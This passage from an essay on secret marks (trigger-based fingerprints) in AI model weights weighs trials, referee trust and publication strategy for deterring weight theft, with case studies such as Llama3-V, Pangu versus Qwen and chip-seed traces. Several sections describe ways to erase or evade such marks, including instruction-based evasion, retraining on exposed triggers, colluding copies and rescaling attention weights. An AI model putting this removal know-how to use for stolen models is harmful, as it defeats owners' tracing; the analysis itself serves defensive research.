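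The unmarked models are necessary because, without them, a detector that labeled every model "marked" would score 100%. The experts shouldn't receive unmarked versions of the same model, since they could find the mark by subtracting one set of weights from the other. If some teams know the scheme and others don't, the trial also measures how much secrecy adds to the mark's durability.

A survival rate alone can be misleading. If 14 of 20 marks survive, the rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval is 46% to 88%, which includes the thief's threshold. If 70 of 100 survive, the interval narrows to 60–79%. Even that interval is too narrow if one team laundered all 100 copies in the same way, because the trial is then closer to one test than to 100 independent ones. An owner could also run several trials and publish only the best, so the referee should announce each trial beforehand and report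 every result.

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access for purposes other than testing marks, so a sealed trial would extend an existing practice. Readers would still have to take the result largely on trust, because they would see a number and very little about how it was obtained.

### Why would a foreign service believe the referee?

Suppose a trial reports 70% survival, and the referee confirms that every copy carries the mark. A thief who trusts the referee puts m at 0.7, and one who doesn't stays at 0.3. If t is the chance that the report is honest and competent, then

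m = 0.7t + 0.3(1 − t),

which reaches the threshold when t is about 0.55. A licensee in the same country might easily grant that much.

A foreign intelligence service has good reasons not to trust a referee's report that the marks exist. The referee probably works in the owner's country and under its laws. That country's government also wants to deter theft, so it would benefit if a false report convinced foreign services. Even if the service believes the referee is honest, it might suspect that the owner supplied specially prepared copies of the model.

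A referee can become more believable by sometimes reporting publicly that a scheme doesn't work. If it passes 90% of working schemes, its approval is strong enough evidence for the thief in the example only if it passes no more than about 35% of schemes that don't work. Referees from several rival countries would be harder to dismiss, but an owner may not want experts from those countries to study its marks.

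An owner could also run a public contest, which requires no trust in a referee. It would publish a small marked model that it doesn't need to keep secret, along with a cryptographic commitment to the key, and invite anyone to try to remove the mark and post the result. When the contest ends, the owner would reveal the key, and everyone could check it against the commitment and run the detector on every entry. No contestant should learn before then whether an entry succeeded, because anyone who could run the detector repeatedly could keep adjusting the model until the mark disappeared. The foreign service could take part under another name. The contest would reveal the scheme, so again it suits only marks that survive a thief who knows how they work. The service would still have to believe that the owner's best model uses the same scheme and that a larger model retains a mark as well as a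 small one does.

Trials may not deter a state that wants the model only for closed networks, where the owner is unlikely ever to check it. They are more useful against companies and criminal groups that plan to sell access.

### Laundering methods that nobody has tried

A trial can test only the methods its experts think of. The thief may have better ones, or may keep the stolen file until someone invents them. If h is the chance the thief finds a working method that the trial missed, a measured survival rate of 0.7 becomes 0.7 × (1 − h), which falls below the threshold once h exceeds about 26%.

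Results on published marks suggest that h can be large. Russinovich and colleagues tested the everyday-English scheme of Nasery, Hayase and colleagues with instructions such as "talk like a pirate". The scheme's detection rate fell from 100% to below 10% in its default set-up. A training option restored it to about 90%, but the model then followed ordinary instructions less reliably. The fall required no attack on the weights, and a trial limited to fine-tuning would have missed it.

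The best reply is to repeat the trial with larger and larger budgets. One result shows only that a certain amount of effort failed, whereas a series shows how quickly the mark weakens as the effort grows. Money that the thief spends on laundering also comes out of the gain. With c, a and L as before, a thief who is sure that the copy is marked and spends x on laundering will steal only if the survival rate is below (100 − x) / 192. Suppose two schemes produce these illustrative results:

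| Spent on laundering (gain = 100) | Theft pays if survival is below | Survival, scheme A | Survival, scheme B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

A single trial at a low budget would rate schemes A and B equally. The full series of trials shows that scheme A deters theft at every budget tested, while a thief willing to spend 50 can profitably steal a model marked with scheme B. A removable mark can therefore be enough for an owner, as long as removing it costs the thief too much of what the model is worth to them.

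This reply works better against persistent attackers than against inventive ones. Yan and colleagues' attack, which inserted idle neurons, needed no training or data, so a larger budget for the older attacks wouldn't have revealed it. Trials need new teams and a reward for new methods, as well as more money.

Suppose ten teams have each tried a new method and none has beaten the mark. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, gives the next new method a 1 in 12 chance of success, well under the 26% limit. But a thief who can develop five new methods and combine them has a 5 in 16 chance, or about 31%, that at least one works, which is high enough to make the theft worthwhile. Ten failures could therefore deter a small group but not a well-funded laboratory.

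Repeated trials will also sometimes break a scheme that is already in use. If the referee publishes the failure, thieves who already have copies learn that they may now be safe to use them. If it keeps quiet, its earlier favourable reports lose much of their value, because nobody can be sure that they are still true.

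## What an owner gives away by using a secret mark

A thief who distrusts every referee may still believe a public catch. If an owner names a company that is running a stolen model, and the company admits it, everyone learns that the marks exist, that somebody checks for them, and that they survived whatever the company did to the file. Suppose that the thief in the running example, who began with an m of 0.3, now puts the chance of a mark at 0.95 and its chance of surviving at 0.7. Then m is about 0.67, well above the threshold of 0.52. (These figures are illustrative, as before.)

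A careful thief will still discount a catch a little as evidence that the marks work. Owners announce successes, so a thief who has heard of three catches can't tell whether the same check missed three other stolen copies or thirty. The owner may also have found the copy through an informant and credited the marks, and the culprit may never have tried to alter the copy to hide its origin.

The bigger problem is on the owner's side, because catching one thief can show the others how to escape.

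### Losing a key and losing a scheme

An owner who checks a model by querying it has to send the triggers to a machine that the thief controls. Natural-looking triggers are hard to spot among millions of ordinary questions, but once accused, the thief knows roughly which period of the logs to search. Adi and colleagues point out that anyone who learns the key from a check can remove the mark by retraining the model on the triggers. They don't consider this a drawback when a trusted judge does the checking, but it is one when the owner wants to convince the public.

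Outsiders will also want to know why odd answers to 20 questions prove a theft. The owner has to explain how it chose the triggers and how rarely an unmarked model would give the same answers, which reveals most of the scheme. Reading the weights reveals nothing to the host during the check, but in court the accused company's experts will ask which weights the owner read and why.

If a marking scheme is exposed, every copy the owner has ever marked with it is at risk, including copies stolen years ago and still not found, which the owner can't re-mark. The damage is smaller if only a key is exposed, because the risk is limited to the copies that share that key and the owner can generate a new key for the next release.

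Whether catching one thief deters others can depend on what the owner has to expose. If the owner exposes only a key, m for other thieves stays at about 0.67. If the owner has to expose the scheme, and the mark's chance of survival then falls to 0.4, m drops to 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, and the thief in the example steals.

An owner can sometimes act on a mark without revealing its key or the marking scheme. The BBC used evidence from TV detection equipment to get search warrants, but not in court. Similarly, a developer could use a mark to identify one customer, then build its case on that customer's emails and access logs. This keeps the mark secret, but other thieves learn nothing about marks from the case. Zero-knowledge proofs could hide the key from the public, but not the scheme.

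### How long would 24,576 marks last?

Adi and colleagues suggest putting several sets of triggers in a model and revealing a different set each time, though they note that too many sets would reduce the model's accuracy. The everyday-English scheme described earlier raises that limit. In their paper on scalable fingerprints, Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 marks into one model with 8 billion parameters without a significant drop in its benchmark scores, whereas earlier schemes allowed a few hundred at most. They make the worst-case assumption that a mark becomes public and useless once the owner has tested it.

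If every mark still worked, 24,576 marks would last for 1,228 accusations at 20 marks each. But when the researchers gave a model with 8,192 marks some ordinary further training, it kept just over 60% of them, and models with more marks kept a smaller share.

When marks are lost, each accusation uses up more of the owner's supply of triggers. The researchers' formula for false alarms assumes an unmarked model has up to a one-in-three chance of giving each expected word. By that formula, 20 matches out of 20 would happen by accident less than once in 50 million times, but 12 out of 20 could happen up to 6% of the time. If 60% of the marks survive, the owner would need about 100 triggers per accusation to push the risk of a false alarm below one in a million, and the supply would last for 245 accusations. The formula is cautious, however. Most of the unmarked models Nasery and colleagues tried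 gave the expected word far less than a tenth of the time, so in practice 12 matches out of 20 would be strong evidence.

All these totals assume that seeing some marks doesn't help a thief remove the rest, which the paper doesn't test. Its experiments assume a thief who knows neither the triggers nor the pattern they share. But a company that has been accused once has 20 examples, all made the same way. The owner picks a common English word and has a chatbot write a sentence that begins with it.

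One of the paper's results suggests that examples of the triggers would help a thief erase marks. Training the model on mathematics problems erased fewer marks than training it on the same number of general instructions, and Nasery and colleagues suspect this is because the mathematics problems are less like the triggers. If they are right, a thief who trained the model on thousands of sentences in the style of the exposed triggers could probably erase more marks than ordinary training does.

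Even a small effect of this kind would considerably reduce the supply of marks. The table below shows what happens if, after each accusation, thieves work out how to remove a fixed share of the owner's unused marks.

| Share of unused marks lost after each accusation | Accusations before the marks run out |
|---|---|
| None | 1,228 |
| 0.1% | about 800 |
| 1% | about 260 |
| 10% | about 45 |

These illustrative figures flatter the owner, who can't tell which of the unused marks thieves have already removed.

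The random abstract images that Adi and colleagues use avoid this problem, but owners of language models can't easily do the same. Random words would be just as independent of one another but are easy to filter, while triggers in natural English tend to resemble one another. Nasery and colleagues, who later evaded this scheme and nine others, recommend marks that are both natural-looking and independent of one another.

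### Thieves who compare copies

Marks also run out faster when thieves work together. Dishonest customers can spot the marks by comparing their copies' answers, then hide them by giving the majority's answer or refusing to reply whenever the copies disagree.

To counter this, Nasery and colleagues put each mark in a random selection of copies. Their simulation has 2,048 customers, each with their own copy, and 2,048 marks, each with a 0.243 probability of going into any given copy. Three colluding customers would then share about 29 marks (0.243³ × 2,048). Their copies agree on those marks, so the thieves have no reason to suspect them. The owner tests the stolen model for every mark and gives each customer a point for each one found that was also in their copy. On the 29 shared marks, each thief scores 29, while an innocent customer would score about 7.

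With more than about 2,048 marks in total, this identified at least one of the three almost every time, though it doesn't guarantee finding the other two. The number of marks needed rises steeply with the size of the group. By the researchers' upper bound, catching one of four thieves takes about 25 times as many marks as catching one of three. They expect groups to stay small in practice, since a group of four has to run four models to answer each question.

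This defence exposes marks much faster. One investigation tests all 2,048 marks, about 500 of which are in any given copy, so a copy with room for 24,576 marks could support about 49 such investigations. Because the copies share marks, each mark exposed in a dispute with one customer is also no longer secret in about a quarter of the other customers' copies.

Thieves can instead merge their copies into a single file. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes marks that make any merged image generator unusable. The owner then doesn't need to trace anyone, but the marks presumably do nothing against thieves who keep their copies separate and compare the outputs.

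### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

Llama3-V, which its team withdrew in 2024, shows how an owner can benefit from having data that nobody else has. The team included two Stanford undergraduates, and the model had reached the top five on Hugging Face's trending list, according to ScheerPost's *Stanford University Team Issues Apology Over Allegations of Copying Chinese Project* (2024). It closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The two had the same structure and configuration file, according to Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code*.

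Those similarities could have come from reusing published code. A stranger similarity was that Llama3-V could read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, Chinese texts written in ink on bamboo more than 2,200 years ago. According to China Daily, ModelBest's team had spent several months scanning the slips and annotating them character by character. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor on the team, said that this data "has never been made public" and that the two models even made the same errors (Sun, 2024).

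Nobody seems to have intended the model's ability to read the slips as a mark, but it was convincing evidence of copying, mainly because the annotated slips were secret. If they had been public, the Llama3-V team could have said that it trained on them too. The shared errors strengthened the evidence, because two teams might both learn to read an ancient script but would be unlikely to misread the same characters in the same way.

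ModelBest gave up very little by publishing the evidence, since it had already released its model openly and its complaint was about the lack of credit. The bamboo-slip test is less useful now, because the next copier can make the model refuse to read the slips. But a developer can repeat the method with any new collection of unpublished data, and a copier who knows the method still has to guess which collection was used.

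The accused mostly accepted the evidence. The two undergraduates apologised on 3 June 2024 and admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024). ScheerPost reported that they also said a third member, who wasn't at Stanford, had written the code. Global Times reported that they took down all references to Llama3-V out of respect for the original work. In their apology, they conceded that the architecture was "very similar", which anyone could see from the public files, so it's unclear how much the bamboo slips contributed to the confession.

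### Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which measures how widely the attention weights vary in each layer and compares the resulting profiles. The two models' profiles had a correlation of 0.927. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim and said it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model.

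This case involved no secrecy, since both models' weights and the method were public. Anyone could repeat the calculation, which is an advantage, but people then argued about what the number meant.

A later paper, *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tested this method and several others on models that differed only in their random starting numbers. These methods couldn't tell the models apart, and Tong and colleagues concluded that the methods mostly track the training data. Models that separate teams trained on similar data might therefore look related. This doesn't clear Huawei, because the models in the experiment also shared a training procedure, while rival companies' procedures normally differ.

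Tong and colleagues propose a test that would be harder to explain away. Even before training, a model is more likely to produce some words than others, depending on its random starting numbers. A faint trace of this bias lasts through training, with a correlation of only about 0.006, but it can be detected with enough random inputs. Companies that use the same data would still start from different random numbers.

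Publishing the original method made it less useful for catching future copiers. A copier who knows which statistic the accuser will compute can change it in minutes. In many models, for example, multiplying one attention matrix by ten and dividing its partner by ten changes the spread of values in both matrices without changing the model's answers. The dispute remains unresolved because Huawei has not admitted copying and there is no secret mark to check.

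### Traces of the chips

In November 2026 Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, published evidence about how several Chinese companies made their models. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* covers six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. The United States restricts exports of Blackwell chips to China.

The traces come from the random numbers used as a model's starting values before training. In PyTorch, the standard software, the order of those numbers depends on how many processing units the chip has. Nvidia's older Hopper chips use 132, while Blackwell chips use 148 or 152. Some starting values barely change during training, so DePue could search about six trillion combinations of random seed and chip layout for one that reproduced them. The best accidental match in a search that large should be about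 8 standard deviations from chance. The strongest evidence for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

Antipov (2026), in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, describes the check on real hardware. A Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting values almost perfectly, 445 of them exactly, but a Hopper chip could not reproduce them. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

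These traces have all the strengths of a secret mark, although nobody planted them. They survived because the developers didn't know there was anything to remove. They can also show that one model was built from another. DePue found that Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as Kimi K3, and suggests it may be the same model with more training. A company that kept a record of its seeds could use them to identify a stolen copy.

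Publication will probably end much of this usefulness for new models, because a developer can now generate its starting values on a different chip or imitate another chip's layout. For Kimi K3, only 13 rows of starting values were still recognisable, and overwriting so few would probably do little harm to the model. But nobody can remove the traces from files that thousands of people have already downloaded, so publication came too late to help the people it exposed. A weight thief, however, still has the file and can remove the traces from it.

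None of the four companies is known to have made an admission. Their agreement matters less than Huawei's did, because DePue published code and samples that let others repeat part of the work, though Antipov noted on 16 November that nobody had independently confirmed all the findings. Unemployment Labs acknowledges that the evidence shows which kind of chip produced the starting values, but not which chips did the training, where they were, or whether anyone broke the export rules.

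### Printer dots

Colour laser printers are a longer test of what happens after a mark is exposed. Many print a faint pattern of yellow dots, each less than a millimetre across, over every page. In October 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, decoded the pattern from Xerox's DocuColor printers. It was a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows that encoded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing.

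Xerox's dots had no separate key, so anyone who knew the layout of the grid could read and forge them.

The dots still went on identifying printers. In 2017, almost 12 years later, a contractor for the US National Security Agency printed a classified report and mailed it to The Intercept, a news site. When the site published a scan, outsiders found the dots and read off the date and the printer's serial number. The dots don't seem to have led to the contractor's arrest, since according to the FBI's affidavit, the agency's records showed that six people had printed the report, and one of them had been in email contact with the site. But the case shows that someone with a lot to lose, working at an intelligence agency, either didn't know about a famous mark or did nothing about it.

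A known mark can therefore keep working against people who act quickly and alone, partly because the printer adds the dots by default and has no setting to turn them off. People who plan ahead can hide the pattern more easily since 2018, when researchers at the Technical University of Dresden released free software that prints extra dots over it. Weight thieves are more likely to plan ahead, and they need to remove the mark from a file only once, while someone who leaks paper has to remember to hide the dots on every page.

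### Three ways to spend a secret

The first option is to keep every mark secret and save it for one important case, such as a rival that builds its main product on stolen weights. The owner then confronts that rival with a key and a scheme that nobody has had a chance to study. This suits an owner who cares more about winning that case than about preventing thefts. But the mark may stop working while the owner waits. If there is a 15% chance each year that someone publishes a method that happens to remove the mark, the mark has only about an even chance of still working after four years. An owner who has never used it may not discover that it has failed until the important case arrives.

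An owner can instead give up the secrecy of an old scheme to make its current one more believable. It might publish exactly how it caught someone with a model that it no longer sells, and say that newer models carry different marks. If this raises a would-be thief's estimate that a new copy is marked from 0.6 to 0.9, and the estimate that the mark survives from 0.5 to 0.6, then m is 0.54, just enough to deter the theft. If the thief learns nothing about the new scheme's durability, m is only 0.45. It would be lower still if the two schemes worked on similar principles, because whatever removes the old marks might remove the new ones. The owner also needs to have caught someone with a stolen old model, because revealing the marks in a model that nobody has stolen shows only that the owner marks its models, not that the marks survive a thief's attempts to remove them.

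An owner could publish every catch and replace the marking scheme often. This comes closest to how LoJack built its reputation, through a steady run of arrests. It is the most persuasive policy but also the hardest to maintain, because good schemes are scarce and each new one starts with little outside testing. Replacing only the keys is far easier, but it is enough only if the marks survive a thief who knows the scheme.

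Frequent publication also gives thieves a reason to wait. A thief can steal a model today, keep it offline, and use it after the owner reveals the scheme in someone else's case. Suppose the thief is certain that the copy is marked. If the mark has a 0.7 chance of surviving, using the model at once means an expected loss of about 134 against a gain of 100. If publication cuts that chance to 0.3, the expected loss falls to about 58, so waiting yields a net gain as long as the model keeps more than 58% of its value.

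A developer whose models are obsolete within a year can therefore publicize the thefts it catches, as long as it withholds the details until those models are worth little. If weights will still be valuable or dangerous in five years, the owner has to assume that a thief will read everything the owner ever publishes about the marks in them.
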